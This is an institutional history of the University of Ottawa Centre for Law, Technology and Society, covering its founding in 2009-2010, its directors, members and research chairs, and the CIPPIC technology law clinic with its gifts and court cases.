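# The University of Ottawa Centre for Law, Technology and Society: Founding and Institutional History

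## How a group of technology law professors became a centre

The University of Ottawa Centre for Law, Technology and Society (CLTS, or the Centre) is a research centre whose members study how law and public policy deal with technology and how technology affects people. Most of its history has been in the university's Faculty of Law, though its membership is now wider. *Shaping Technology for Society Conference*, the university's account of an anniversary event in October 2025, lists 27 faculty members from law, arts, engineering and the social sciences, 16 associate members at other universities, and more than 150 fellows, researchers and students. According to the university, their subjects include intellectual property, privacy, digital media, security and traditional knowledge. In its publicity, the Centre calls itself "Canada's premier research hub" in its field.

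A handful of law professors had taught, published and won grants together for about a decade before the Centre formally existed, and much of what the university now celebrates as the Centre's history is their work from that period.

### The Faculty of Law, and what a centre adds to it

Canada has two systems of private law, which covers contracts, property, families and injuries. Quebec has a civil code in the French tradition, while the other provinces use the common law, which English judges built up case by case. The University of Ottawa is in Ontario, just across the river from Quebec, and its Faculty of Law teaches both systems in separate sections.

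According to the University of Ottawa's *Reunion* (2022), a history that five students compiled from archives and interviews, the Civil Law Section began in 1953, after Quebec's legislature had made it possible for Ottawa law graduates to join the Quebec bar. The Common Law Section followed in 1957, when the Law Society of Upper Canada, Ontario's legal regulator, stopped requiring every future lawyer in the province to attend the society's own school. The two sections shared a floor of the arts building and, at first, a dean, but each had its own council, staff, programme and degree.

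Technology law at Ottawa developed mainly on the common law side. The University of Ottawa's *Faculty members* page for the Centre now also lists Karen Eltis and Mistrale Goudreau of the Civil Law Section and Elizabeth Dubois of the communication department. A research centre suits this mix of members. According to the university's *Research centres and institutes*, such centres operate outside the existing academic units, are nearly always interdisciplinary, and undergo annual and seven-yearly reviews.

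The benefit of a centre to professors who already have salaries, students and grants is less obvious. Ottawa's environmental law professors already had a clinic, a speaker series and regular conferences when the board of governors approved their Centre for Environmental Law and Global Sustainability. Its head, Heather McLeod-Kilmurray, told Canadian Lawyer in *U of O gets new enviro law centre* that "we just decided that the time was right to institutionalize it all". She expected the new status to help with branding, fundraising and outreach. There was no money for a building. Judging by this case, a centre is mostly a name that outsiders can recognise and give money to, plus a structure for work already under way. The technology law professors also wanted a full executive director, and their search for one is the first public trace of the Centre.

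### Geist, Kerr and the first programme

Michael Geist, who works on internet law, arrived in 1998. In the autumn of 1999, Geist began recruiting Ian Kerr from the University of Western Ontario, where Kerr held a joint post in law, philosophy, and information and media studies, according to OpenUM's *Ian Kerr*. *In Memoriam* (Geist, 2019) describes Kerr's visit, which included tours of the law school and the city's restaurants and dinner at Geist's house. Geist's closing argument was that Ottawa was so well placed for technology law and policy that a leading programme would grow there with or without Kerr. Twenty years later, writing the day after Kerr's death, Geist withdrew that claim and credited Kerr with making it happen.

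Technology law was a tiny field. *Ian Kerr 1965-2019* (2019), by a friend and co-author, reprints a comic autobiographical note in which Kerr called Geist "the only other canadian common law colleague" working on the subject. The note is not a reliable count, but Adam Dodek, dean of the Common Law Section when Kerr died, gave a similar account in *A Life Well-Lived in Legal Education and Beyond* (Slaw, 2019). He wrote that "ethics, law and technology" barely existed as an area of practice in 1999, and that deans who saw their job as training the lawyers of today do not hire people like Kerr.

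Dodek writes that Kerr was "hired in 1999", but the University of Ottawa and OpenUM both give 2000 as the year Kerr joined. Both dates can be right if Kerr accepted the job soon after the autumn visit and started the next year. Kerr received a Canada Research Chair, a federally funded professorship, in 2001.

Kerr's arrival is also the best clue to why the university celebrated "25 years" of technology law, ethics and policy in October 2025, which implies a start in 2000. No formal act seems to explain that date, and Geist, in Canadian Lawyer's *Michael Geist on tech law* (2021), dated the first work on the programme to the late 1990s. The anniversary text also conflates the programme with the Centre, crediting the Centre with a quarter-century of growth although the event marked its fifteenth anniversary.

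### Courses and a journal

The group's most lasting early creation was a master's degree, the LLM with a concentration in law and technology. Geist credits Kerr with leading the work on it, while the university says he helped create it. The degree covers both how technology affects law and how law regulates technology, and students can take it in English or French, according to the University of Ottawa's *Master of Laws (LLM) and Concentration Law and Technology*. Marcelo (2005), a Brazilian student about to move to Ottawa for the course, wrote on a student forum that "we are fans of Michael Geist, Ian Kerr, Daniel Gervais and the whole Faculty".

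Students in the first professional law degree (then the LLB, now the JD) could specialise too. Under the current rules of the Law and Technology Option, they complete their first year, then take a set of compulsory and optional courses and write a major paper. Some version of the option has existed for at least twenty years, since one alumnus, Andy Kaplan-Myrth, joined the Ontario bar in 2006 with an Ottawa "LL.B. (Law & Technology)". Kerr also built a joint course with the University of Puerto Rico, which students called Techno-Rico, and Geist later modelled a joint course with the University of Haifa on it.

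From 2003 to 2009 the group also had its own journal, the *University of Ottawa Law and Technology Journal*, which the university describes as bilingual, peer-reviewed, run by faculty, and open to work on any technology and any area of law. Some library records start it in 2004, perhaps because the first issue took a while to appear. Elizabeth Judge, a specialist in intellectual property and privacy, was a founding editor and its editor-in-chief. Like much else the group did in these years, the journal was partly used for teaching. According to Expertise Finder's *Elizabeth F. Judge, University of Ottawa*, Judge turned the editing into a course that trained LLB and graduate students in legal research. The journal stopped in the same year that the group began to turn itself into a centre, though nothing shows that one caused the other.

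### On the Identity Trail

The group's biggest project before 2009 was a study of anonymity. The *Ottawa Citizen* reported the grant on 11 December 2003, and *University of Ottawa's new anonymity research project* (McCullagh, 2003) brought the article to a wider technology audience. Kerr, then 38, would receive $1 million a year for four years from the federal government and several industry partners. The newspaper called the grant the second largest award for legal research ever made by the federal Social Sciences and Humanities Research Council (SSHRC).

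The project was called *On the Identity Trail*, and its subtitle paired anonymity with authentication. Authentication is the checking that a shop, a website or a border guard does to establish who somebody is. The more of it there is, the less people can do anonymously. Kerr's team studied what this gradual loss of anonymity meant in law, ethics and politics, and what could be done about it. Kerr supervised the work, which was divided into many small projects. Participants included Ontario's privacy commissioner Ann Cavoukian, the American privacy advocate Marc Rotenberg, the cryptographer David Chaum and Steve Mann, a pioneer of wearable computers. The faculty's new technology law clinic, the Canadian Internet Policy and Public Interest Clinic (CIPPIC), also took part. CIPPIC's *On the Identity Trail Project* attributes the funding to a SSHRC programme called Initiatives on the New Economy.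 The university's obituary of Kerr calls it a SSHRC Partnership Grant, but the clinic's account is more reliable because the clinic took part in the project.

When the project wound down in April 2008, its organisers published a tally, which Michel-Adrien (2008) quoted at length in *University of Ottawa Privacy and Online Identity Research Project*. It lists 54 journal articles, 43 book chapters, two books and 217 invited papers and contributions. These figures measure activity and are weak evidence of influence. The student figures are more relevant to the Centre's history. The project issued 177 research assistant contracts, 119 of them to students in their first law degree, 32 to LLM students, 17 to doctoral students and nine to postdoctoral researchers. Five of the assistants went on to clerk at the Supreme Court of Canada. Another, Alex Cameron, returned to speak at the 2025 anniversary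 as co-chair of the privacy and cybersecurity group at Fasken, a large Canadian law firm.

Some of the output was for the general public. CIPPIC researchers wrote a manual on how to request government records in each of Canada's 14 jurisdictions, and the project made two films on the "reasonable expectation of privacy", the idea courts use to decide when a search has gone too far.

The main scholarly result was *Lessons from the Identity Trail*, a book of 28 contributions published a year later. It was Oxford University Press's first book under a Creative Commons licence, which let anyone read it free online (Geist, 2009). Five chapters compare the law on anonymity in Canada, the United States, Britain, the Netherlands and Italy. According to these chapters, none of the five countries gave anonymity much protection, and support was growing for rules that make people identify themselves. The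 Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada (2009), which hosted the launch on 8 April, gave the example of shops that record a driver's licence number when a customer returns a purchase.

Kerr said at the time that many of the team had suspected as much from the start, and "it turns out we were right". A finding that confirms its researchers' suspicions deserves a second look, but the comparison seems solid enough as an account of five legal systems. It gives weaker support to the Commissioner's broader claim about laws "around the world", since all five countries are rich Western democracies.

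### The advertisement and the opening

Eleven days after the book launch, on 19 April 2009, the technology law group advertised for a new director of CIPPIC and an executive director of the "University of Ottawa Centre for Law, Technology and Society", which did not yet officially exist. Geist (2009), in *University of Ottawa Tech Law Group is Hiring*, described the second post as "part of a transition toward a formal Centre status". Both jobs were still open on 11 June, eight days before the deadline, and Geist (2009), in *U of Ottawa Tech Group Still Hiring*, still wrote that the group "will be formalizing into a Centre".

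By February 2010, the Centre was no longer described in the future tense. Geist (2010), in *Taking Stock of Tech*, invited readers to its launch conference on Friday 5 March, which was free for students and had a modest fee for everyone else. The name may not have been quite settled, because four days before the opening Geist (2010), in *Globe on Benkler Study and Upcoming Keynote at U of Ottawa*, called it the Centre for Law, Technology and Ethics.

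The keynote speaker was Yochai Benkler, a Harvard law professor and co-director of the Berkman Center for Internet and Society, which was a model of sorts for law schools with ambitions in this area. He was a shrewd choice for a new centre that wanted policymakers to notice it. He had recently finished a study of broadband networks around the world for the Federal Communications Commission, the American telecoms regulator, and its conclusions about Canada had caused much argument there.

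Three panels followed. One was on open government, the idea that public bodies should publish their data for anyone to use. A committee of Ottawa's council had discussed open data that same week, on 1 March, and the blogger at datalibre.ca's *Taking Stock of Tech* left thinking the idea was new to every councillor in the room. Another panel covered mapping technologies, and the third covered what social networks such as Facebook meant for privacy, gender and ethics.

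Mapping was a privacy topic too. Harlan Onsrud, a specialist in geographic information, gave a talk on "ubiquitous tracking". The University of Maine's *Onsrud Speaks at Law and Technology Centers* summarises it as a forecast of pervasive surveillance and a discussion of technical and legal ways to protect both privacy and corporate free speech. The catalogue entry for a contribution by Cuijpers, Onsrud and colleagues in *Taking stock of Tech* includes the keywords geospatial data, copyright and Google Street View, the company's street-level photographs of public places.

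The programme was about information: who can get online, who collects data on people and places, and who else may see it. These questions dated from the Identity Trail years, with Facebook and Street View as new examples. Kerr was already teaching about the line between humans and machines, but Geist's announcements listed no panel on robots or artificial intelligence.

### Founded in 2009 or 2010?

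The University of Ottawa Centre for Law, Technology and Society has given two founding years. Its donation page reads "Founded in 2009", but the Centre celebrated its fifteenth anniversary in October 2025, which implies 2010. The donation text is probably older than the anniversary account, since it lists 24 faculty members rather than 27, so the Centre may have come to prefer the later date.

Geist's posts suggest that the change of status came between 11 June 2009, when it was still pending, and 16 February 2010, when the Centre was announcing its launch. The university most likely gave its approval in the second half of 2009, which would make both dates right, one for the approval and the other for the launch. The use of the name proves little by itself, since the group was already using it in the April advertisement.

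No dated decision that would settle the matter has come to light from the Senate, the board of governors or the Faculty of Law. It is also unclear which body approved the centre. A 2012 version of the University of Ottawa's *Administration Committee* terms of reference gives a committee of the president and vice-presidents the power to approve new research centres, with "due regard to the authority of the Senate". But *Canadian Lawyer* credited the board of governors with approving the environmental law centre.

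No one is named as having proposed the centre, either. The university calls Kerr "a founding member", which implies there were others, and in his 2009 posts Geist always describes the group as changing its own status. Geist and Kerr are the obvious candidates because they planned the original programme around a kitchen table, but the proposal could just as easily have come from the whole group, as the environmental lawyers' proposal did.

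## Directors, members and research chairs

Michael Geist seems to have been the Centre's first director. His curriculum vitae from December 2017 lists "Director, Centre for Technology, Law & Society, 2009 - 2016" among his university duties (Geist, 2017). The words in the name are in a different order, but he almost certainly meant this Centre. The entry also supports 2009 as the founding year, at least by Geist's account.

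### A director and a board

Under the University of Ottawa's membership rules for the Centre, the board appoints professors as members for three academic years and can renew their appointments without limit. Either the director or any third of the board can propose a candidate, so the director cannot keep someone out just by not nominating them. The director chooses fellows after consulting the board, and admits postdoctoral researchers and students on the recommendation of a professor who is already a member. There is no formal application process; professors who want to join contact the director or a member they already work with.

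The board appears to be a new name for the Management Committee, which approved new members in 2017 and 2018. In April 2024 the University of Ottawa listed ten people on that committee. Seven were from the Common Law Section: Geist, Jane Bailey, Jeremy de Beer, Elizabeth Judge, Florian Martin-Bariteau, Marina Pavlović and Teresa Scassa. Mistrale Goudreau came from the Civil Law Section, Mary Cavanagh from information studies and Valerie Steeves from criminology. The Common Law Section therefore still had a majority about fifteen years after the founding. The June 2026 members list no longer includes a committee or a board.

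In 2012, the university's senior committee that could create research centres also approved their governance and budgets, according to the University of Ottawa. There seems to be no public information on how the university chooses the Centre's director or how long a director's term lasts.

### The line of directors

In 2009 the group advertised for an executive director, a separate job from Geist's. Madelaine Saginur held the post at some point and may have been the first to do so. *Madelaine Saginur*, an undated biography from the publisher Irwin Law, describes her as a former intellectual property lawyer who had also worked as a researcher in Montreal and published on bioethics and health law. The post was no longer on the Centre's staff list in June 2026, when all four people listed were assistants of various kinds.

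Martin-Bariteau followed Geist as director, though possibly not immediately. He came to Ottawa in September 2016 from the Université de Montréal, where he had lectured in law and computer science. He was director by 18 May 2017, according to an archived University of Ottawa list of research centres, and his second mandate began on 1 September 2021. If his first mandate lasted five years, he became director in the month he arrived, three months before he received his doctorate. A four-year mandate would have started in September 2017, after the date of the archived list, so he would have had to serve in an interim capacity first.

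Karen Eltis of the Civil Law Section has the term that is hardest to date. Irwin Law's *Karen Eltis*, also undated, calls her "the former co-director" of the Centre but does not name the other co-director. She may have served alongside Geist, giving each half of the law faculty a director, or filled in between Geist and Martin-Bariteau. The same biography calls her director of the Human Rights Centre. John Packer held a post of that description by May 2017, which is weak evidence that she was co-director during the Geist years.

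On 1 July 2022 Martin-Bariteau went on academic leave, and Pavlović and Steeves became interim co-directors, according to the University of Ottawa's *Marina Pavlović and Valerie Steeves appointed Interim Directors*. Martin-Bariteau spent 2022-2023 as a fellow of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society. Pavlović works on consumer rights in digital markets. Steeves studies how new technologies affect human rights, and tracked young people's use of new media from 2004 to 2020. She is the first known leader of the Centre from outside the Faculty of Law.

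The university expected Martin-Bariteau back on 1 July 2023. It listed him as director in April 2024, and the University of Ottawa's *Florian Martin-Bariteau* still did in September 2026. Apart from the interim year and any role Eltis had, two people have led the Centre for almost its entire existence.

### Who the members are

The Centre's "full-time" professors are employed full-time by the university, not by the Centre. To qualify as a "Faculty member", a professor has to teach, publish, give talks or seek funding in at least one of the Centre's areas. To be renewed, the professor should also have taken part in the Centre's activities and, where possible, mentioned the affiliation in related research. These duties are light, and the membership figures don't measure how much time professors give to the Centre.

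| Date | Faculty members | Associate members |
|---|---|---|
| June 2017 | 19 | not given |
| January 2018 | 21 | 7 |
| April 2024 | 23 | 13 |
| September 2025 | 27 | 16 |
| June 2026 | 29 | 16 |

The 24 on the Centre's undated donation page would fit between April 2024 and the summer of 2025, but could be older.

The largest single increase in membership came in June 2017, when the Management Committee approved six professors. The University of Ottawa's announcement implies that the Centre had about 13 members before then. Wolfgang Alschner was applying data science to trade and investment treaties. Thomas Burelli studied how scientists and Indigenous communities exchange traditional knowledge. Suzanne Bouclin, Jena McGill and Amy Salyzyn were working together on apps that give people legal help. Cavanagh, whose subjects included public libraries and social media, came from the Faculty of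 Arts.

On 4 January 2018, according to a University of Ottawa news list, the committee added Elizabeth Dubois from communication, who studied how social media bots affect political opinion, and Michael Pal, an election lawyer. It also appointed seven associate members. Associate members are full-time professors, at Ottawa or elsewhere, who are active in the Centre's projects. The university said five of the seven helped lead Open AIR, a research network on African innovation, from Johannesburg, Cape Town, Cairo and Nairobi. Another was Jason Millar, a former postdoctoral fellow at the Centre who was then at Stanford. He later joined Ottawa's engineering school and became a Faculty member of the Centre. Associate status also lets the Centre keep ties with people who leave the university. Colleen Flood, who ran Ottawa's health law centre in 2017, is now dean of law at Queen's University and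 an associate member.

Two more lawyers, Douglas Sarro and Vanessa Gruben, joined in August 2025, according to the University of Ottawa's *CLTS New Members 2025* (2025). Since then the growth has come from outside law. In September 2025, 21 of the 27 members were in the Faculty of Law. By June 2026, the University of Ottawa's newer list had 29 members, with 20 in law, four in arts, four in social sciences and one, Millar, in engineering. The University of Ottawa announced three of the newcomers together: Étienne Brown, a philosopher of the digital public sphere; Daniel Paré, from communication; and Pag-yendu Yentcharé, who works on technology and environmental governance. Thomas Hervé Mboa Nkoudou, also from communication, joined over the same period. Cavanagh and Matt Malone, the Samuelson-Glushko assistant professor, dropped off the list during those months.

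The figure of a further "more than 150 fellows, researchers and students" is harder to check, because the June 2026 list names only a selection of 13 graduate students. The number is plausible, since students can count as affiliates by enrolling in a graduate programme the Centre supports or by having a member as supervisor. Some people also appear twice, such as Suzie Dunn, who is both an associate member, as a professor at Dalhousie University, and a doctoral candidate.

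### How a research chair works

The Centre's publicity gives its research chairs nearly as much prominence as its members. The best known kind is the Canada Research Chair, from a federal programme that dates from 2000. The programme allots chairs to each university according to how much money its researchers win from the three federal research agencies, including SSHRC. Researchers cannot apply on their own, so the university nominates them, and at least three outside experts review each nomination.

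The Canada Research Chairs Program's *Nominate a Chair* describes two tiers of chair. Tier 1 is for researchers whom their peers regard as world leaders, and it brings the university $200,000 a year for seven years. Tier 2 is for researchers at an earlier stage and brings $100,000 a year for five years, plus $20,000 a year for research in a first term. Either can be renewed once. A university can also move someone from Tier 2 to Tier 1 after an open competition, although the program does not intend Tier 2 as a feeder for Tier 1.

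Geist received his chair in 2003 and renewed it in 2008. He later renewed it for seven years at Tier 1, according to the University of Ottawa's *Michael Geist Renews Tier 1 Canada Research Chair*. These dates would fit two Tier 2 terms followed by two Tier 1 terms, ending around 2027. Under the current rules, he could not then hold another Tier 1 chair at any university.

The University of Ottawa created its own University Research Chairs to recognise "outstanding and sustained research accomplishments" by its professors, according to an archived version of the university's *Research Chairs*. Each chair lasts five years. The university's *URC* rules allow one renewal if both the dean and a university evaluation committee recommend it. External reviewers assess renewals, but no federal body has to approve them. Holders may negotiate with the dean to teach one fewer single-semester course a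 year.

### The twelve chairs

In June 2026, eight members of the Centre held Canada Research Chairs and four held University Research Chairs.

| Holder | Subject of the chair | Type | Home |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kelly Bronson | Science and society | Canada | Social Sciences |
| Céline Castets-Renard | International and comparative law of AI | Canada | Civil Law |
| Jennifer Chandler | Law and ethics of brain technologies | Canada | Common Law |
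| Jeremy de Beer | Innovation and intellectual property law | Canada | Common Law |
| Michael Geist | Internet and e-commerce law | Canada | Common Law |
| Jason Millar | Ethical engineering of AI and robotics | Canada | Engineering |
| David Murakami Wood | Critical surveillance and security studies | Canada | Social Sciences |
| Teresa Scassa | Information law and policy | Canada | Common Law |
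| Paul Daly | Administrative law and governance | University | Common Law |
| Elizabeth Dubois | Politics, communication and technology | University | Arts |
| Florian Martin-Bariteau | Technology and society | University | Common Law |
| Chidi Oguamanam | Sustainable bio-innovation, Indigenous knowledge systems and global knowledge governance | University | Common Law |

Geist's chair now deals largely with what internet companies should owe to people harmed by their users. Governments once gave platforms legal immunity for what users did. In its account of his programme, the University of Ottawa cites disinformation, cyberbullying and online defamation among the reasons to reconsider that immunity.

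Scassa's Tier 1 chair dates from late 2017, when the University of Ottawa described its subject as the ownership, control and transparency of information and data. The university's *Nine Canada Research Chairs* lists her again as a recipient, along with de Beer and Chandler. Hers was probably a renewal, because a seven-year term would have been ending.

De Beer, who also holds a Tier 1 chair, asks how intellectual property rules can reward innovation and still spread its benefits fairly. One of the University of Ottawa's examples is education, which needs a good supply of books and journal articles that students can also access. Chandler previously held a chair in organ and tissue donation and now holds one on devices that interact with the brain. Chandler plans to use very detailed interviews to find out what it is like to live with these devices and act through them. According to the University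 of Ottawa's *Shaping the future of law and innovation*, the aim is to bring users' views into debates about design and policy.

Martin-Bariteau held his University Research Chair for a first term from 2020 to 2025 and then renewed it, according to the University of Ottawa's *At the frontiers of technology and society*. His earlier work under the chair included blockchains, AI and cybersecurity. The second term focuses on the governance of algorithmic platforms and on quantum technologies.

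### Why the counts differ

The university has at various times credited the Centre with three, four, six and seven Canada Research Chairs. Most of these figures can be reconciled using the Centre's current roster, the University of Ottawa's *Research Chairs*, which lists Bronson's and Daly's chairs as "affiliated" and leaves them out of its totals.

According to an undated University of Ottawa description, the Centre had three Canada Research Chairs and four University Research Chairs. The April 2024 members list gives the same numbers if Bronson and Daly are left out. Geist, Millar and Scassa held the federal chairs, and Castets-Renard, Dubois, Martin-Bariteau and Oguamanam held the university chairs. Oguamanam's chair dates from August 2022, when ABS Canada reported it, and Castets-Renard later moved to a federal chair, so the description was probably written between 2022 and 2024.

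The count of seven and three comes from the University of Ottawa's announcement of Martin-Bariteau's renewal in 2025, and it matches the September 2025 members list in the same way. The roster has only six because it omits Chandler. It includes de Beer, whose chair the university announced alongside Chandler's, so the page's age probably doesn't explain the omission.

The four chairs on the University of Ottawa's donation page are harder to date. They could be the three plus Bronson, or the three plus Castets-Renard after the move. They could also date from before 2019, when Ian Kerr still held a chair.

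The number of Centre members listed with Canada Research Chairs doubled from four to eight between April 2024 and September 2025. The increase came from existing members gaining chairs, not from the Centre having new positions to offer. The four new chairholders were Castets-Renard, Chandler, de Beer and Murakami Wood.

### What it means to host a chair

The university says that the Centre "hosts" or "houses" these chairs, and the University of Ottawa's *Jeremy De Beer* places de Beer's chair "at" the Centre, but the Centre does not control their funding or appointments. "Chairs are awarded to institutions", according to the Tri-agency Institutional Programs Secretariat, the federal office that runs the programme. The Secretariat pays the university every quarter. The university keeps a separate account for each grant and must authorize all spending from it. When Kerr renewed his chair in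 2017, the resulting $1.5 million was going to "uOttawa", according to the announcement.

Under the University of Ottawa's renewal procedure for federal chairs, the office of the vice-president for research first asks whether the holder's dean supports renewal. If the dean is opposed, the process ends. Otherwise, the holder submits a performance report and a research plan of up to six pages each, outside reviewers comment, and a university committee recommends whether to send a full application to the federal programme. The holder cannot appeal. The Centre's director and board have no formal role in renewals either, though a dean could consult them informally.

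The Centre can give a chairholder publicity, events, colleagues and, when there is room, an office. In return, it expects members to make its name visible in their publications and grant applications. This arrangement is closer to the wording for Martin-Bariteau's own chair, which the Centre "supports".

The Centre may be most useful to the university when it nominates someone for a research chair. Federal reviewers assess the setting in which a chairholder will work, including the chances to collaborate with people in related fields, and the university can point to the Centre's 29 professors. However, if Geist's last term does end around 2027, the university will decide what to do with the position, and it could nominate someone from another field, such as economics.

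## The legal clinics and the money behind the Centre

CIPPIC, the faculty's technology law clinic, dates from 2003, six years before the technology law group had a centre. Students at the clinic work on real cases alongside lawyers. Its first money came from a lawsuit against Amazon.com, and it has depended on grants and gifts ever since.

### A clinic paid for by a lawsuit

In a class action, one person sues on behalf of many people with the same complaint. If the lawyers cannot find everyone, or each person's share would be tiny, a judge can direct the money to a related public purpose. Lawyers call this a cy-près award, from an old French phrase meaning roughly "as near as possible".

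CIPPIC seems to have begun with money from a class action against Amazon.com. According to CIPPIC's *About Us*, a judge ordered that the proceeds go to the University of Ottawa to start a technology law clinic, and an Ontario government research programme matched the amount. Neither CIPPIC nor the university names the lawsuit, so it is hard to tell how close the clinic's work was to the original complaint.

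The Wire Report's *CNM Short Takes* (2003) put the total at $500,000 and credited Michael Geist with winning it. If Ontario matched the award dollar for dollar, each source gave about $250,000. The newsletter described a clinic set up "with the universities of Ottawa, Carleton, Queen's and McMaster", while CIPPIC's history mentions only Ottawa. The provincial programme, the Ontario Research Network for Electronic Commerce, existed to support research at several universities, so the other three were probably funding partners rather than co-owners of the clinic.

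The university says that Geist started the clinic. According to The Wire Report's *Ontario schools found Internet law clinic* (2003), Geist expected in January 2003 that it would open around March and thought it was too soon to predict which big cases it might take. By October the clinic was filing submissions. A University of Ottawa list of its early news includes photographers' copyright, the public database of people who register internet domain names, and radio tags used to track consumer goods.

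### What the clinic does

CIPPIC's lawyers and students write to regulators and parliamentary committees, advise clients for free and publish guides for the public. The clinic also goes to court, most often as an intervener, an outsider the court allows to make arguments in someone else's case. Sometimes it brings the case itself. It has challenged a copyright registration that names an AI program as an author, and in January 2026 it asked the Competition Tribunal for permission to bring a case against Apple over its app store.

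CIPPIC chooses cases partly by whether they suit students. The University of Ottawa says 20 to 30 students take part each year. Volunteers commit to at least three hours a week, according to CIPPIC's *For Students*, and upper-year students can earn three credits a term as interns. Some graduates also do their articling there, the supervised work required before joining the bar. One former intern, Kaitlyn Margison, told the university that the clinic taught her things coursework could not. She went on to a large business law firm and then to a clerkship at the Federal Court. The university tells her story in a fundraising series, so it probably chose a favourable example.

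In an early case, CIPPIC asked the Federal Court in December 2005 to review the federal privacy commissioner's decision that she had no power to investigate a data broker based in the United States. The clinic won in February 2007, according to CIPPIC. On 21 May 2007, the commissioner's office gave the clinic $50,000 to study online privacy threats, according to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Disclosure of Grant and Contribution Awards Over $25,000* (2007).

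### *Douez v. Facebook* and other rulings

Deborah Douez, a Facebook user in British Columbia, sued the company for using her name and picture in advertisements without her consent, and wanted to represent other users in the province. Facebook's terms required users to sue in California, and Canadian courts normally enforce such a clause unless the plaintiff shows "strong cause" not to. The case reached the Supreme Court of Canada, where CIPPIC intervened.

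In June 2017 the court ruled by four to three that Douez could sue in her home province. Three of the four judges in the majority found strong cause not to enforce the clause, mainly because consumers cannot bargain with Facebook and because privacy rights are too important to leave to courts elsewhere. The fourth, Rosalie Abella, went further and held that the clause itself was unenforceable. The court did not decide whether Facebook had broken the law.

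For CIPPIC, this case was part of a long campaign about standard form contracts, which customers must accept in full or not at all. The clinic had already intervened in a case about Dell's terms, and in 2018 it filed arguments in another about the phone company Telus. It then won a research grant from the Law Foundation of Ontario to gather evidence on how such contracts keep consumers out of court, according to the University of Ottawa's *CIPPIC receives LFO grant on access to justice and standard form contracts*. David Fewer, then the clinic's director, led the project with Marina Pavlović and two articling students.

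An intervener's influence is hard to measure because judges often hear similar points from the parties. A case about whether federal privacy law covers Google's search engine provides somewhat better evidence. According to the law firm TJL's *Reference regarding PIPEDA*, a Federal Court judge agreed with CIPPIC in July 2021 on both of the questions before her, though this doesn't prove that CIPPIC changed her mind. An appeal court upheld the result by two to one in 2023.

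The clinic, CIPPIC, probably makes the most difference when no one else appears in court to oppose a claim. Voltage, a film company, accused internet subscribers of sharing its movies and asked for default judgment, which a court can grant when defendants do not respond. CIPPIC intervened to oppose the request, and in September 2023 the Federal Court of Appeal confirmed that Voltage could not have default judgment. Voltage then sought to appeal to the Supreme Court, which let CIPPIC join as a full party and then, in June 2024, declined to hear the appeal.

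Other results are less clear. In 2024 the Federal Court ruled that a reader with a validly obtained password could use it for fair dealing, the limited copying that copyright law permits. CIPPIC intervened when the publisher, Blacklock's Reporter, appealed. In March 2026 the appeal court found that the dispute no longer had any practical point and set aside the lower court's declarations. CIPPIC reported in a headline that the legal analysis was "left standing", a fairly optimistic description of the ruling.

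### How the clinic came to be "at" the Centre

The job notice Geist posted in April 2009 treated the clinic and the future Centre as parts of one technology law group. The clinic still describes itself as based at the Faculty of Law, but *CIPPIC*, a page on the Centre's website, places it at both the Centre and the Faculty.

The newer wording goes back at least to the Law Foundation grant for research on consumer contracts, which the university announced in about 2018 or 2019 as going to a clinic "at" the Centre. There may never have been a formal transfer. The University of Ottawa's *Assistant, Associate, or Full Professor and Director* posting for a new clinic director, with a closing date of January 2026, did not mention the Centre. The director would report to the clinic's own Governance Committee of professors and outside experts, and applicants were to send questions to the dean of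 the Common Law Section.

The clinic and the Centre are linked mostly through people. The University of Ottawa made Matt Malone a Faculty member of the Centre when he became clinic director, and did the same for his successor. Centre members also work on the clinic's cases. Pavlović and Jeremy de Beer, for example, were Fewer's co-counsel when he argued a defamation case at the Supreme Court in November 2017.

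### The Samuelson-Glushko gifts

CIPPIC's full name now begins with "Samuelson-Glushko", after Pamela Samuelson and Robert Glushko, a married couple who are both professors at the University of California, Berkeley. Samuelson teaches law, and Glushko is a cognitive scientist and entrepreneur. They seem to have given money three times, which accounts for some of the confusion about dates.

CIPPIC (2007) announced the first gift, US$100,000 from Glushko, on 31 January 2007. In August 2008, CIPPIC (2008) reported a "large donation" from the couple but gave no amount. With that gift, the clinic joined a network that the couple already supported at four American law schools. CIPPIC now dates a single "transformative gift" from both donors to 2007. It may be treating the two gifts as one, or the couple may have agreed to the second gift in 2007.

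The third gift was much bigger: $1 million over five years, according to Bryan Demchinsky, writing for the university. It was to create a Samuelson-Glushko Professorship, whose holder would run the clinic. The faculty used the money to recruit Vivek Krishnamurthy from Harvard's technology law clinic. Demchinsky also credited the couple with "seed funding" for CIPPIC, but their first recorded gift came almost four years after the Amazon and Ontario money.

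The University of Ottawa has called the $1 million an "endowment", which is misleading. A university normally keeps an endowment invested and spends only part of the return. At a payout of 4 per cent, $1 million would provide $40,000 a year indefinitely. This gift paid for far more than that a year, but only for a while.

It is a little unclear how long the money from the gift lasts. The university dates the gift to 2018, so five annual payments should have ended by about 2023, but it wrote in a 2025 article that the money would run out "this year". Perhaps the payments started late, or the university spent less while the professorship was vacant.

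### After the gift

The clinic has changed directors often since then. An old version of its website lists Fewer as director in one place and tells donors to contact Krishnamurthy, "our Director", in another, probably because someone updated only half the page when Fewer took over again. Malone followed on 1 January 2025. The University of Ottawa gives the day, and the Balsillie School's *Matt Malone* gives the year.

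Malone soon left, and Fewer filled in as interim director. Applications for a successor closed on 9 January 2026, and by March Malone had a fellowship at the Balsillie School of International Affairs. Bassem Awad, a former judge in Egypt and Abu Dhabi who had founded an intellectual property clinic at Western University, joined the University of Ottawa in July 2026, according to the university. He now directs CIPPIC and holds the Samuelson-Glushko professorship.

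Samuelson and Glushko do not appear to have announced a fourth gift, though the professorship still has their names. The university may have taken on the director's salary. It advertised the job as a tenure-track post on its ordinary pay scale, which started at $99,377 for an assistant professor, and a university would be unlikely to fund a tenure-track post with a gift that was about to end. But the posting also made the director responsible for fundraising, so the clinic evidently still needs donors for the rest of its budget.

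The Law Foundation of Ontario made a $4.2 million grant to the Faculty of Law. The foundation's funding has supported student placements at CIPPIC and other clinics, according to the University of Ottawa's *$4.2M grant strengthens access to justice and experiential learning at Faculty*. CIPPIC's share is unclear. In October 2026 the clinic was advertising for two lawyers, so it either had the money to pay them or expected to get it.

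The clinic also still relies partly on small research grants, as it did in its early years. In 2005 it received $30,000 for work on copyright reform from a fund set up by Bob Young, co-founder of the software company Red Hat, and the Ontario network matched the grant, according to CIPPIC's *News*. The network then offered up to $100,000 for a study of unfair online contracts between March 2006 and December 2007. CIPPIC reported that this money matched donations in kind from private law firms, so the clinic had to find the firms first.

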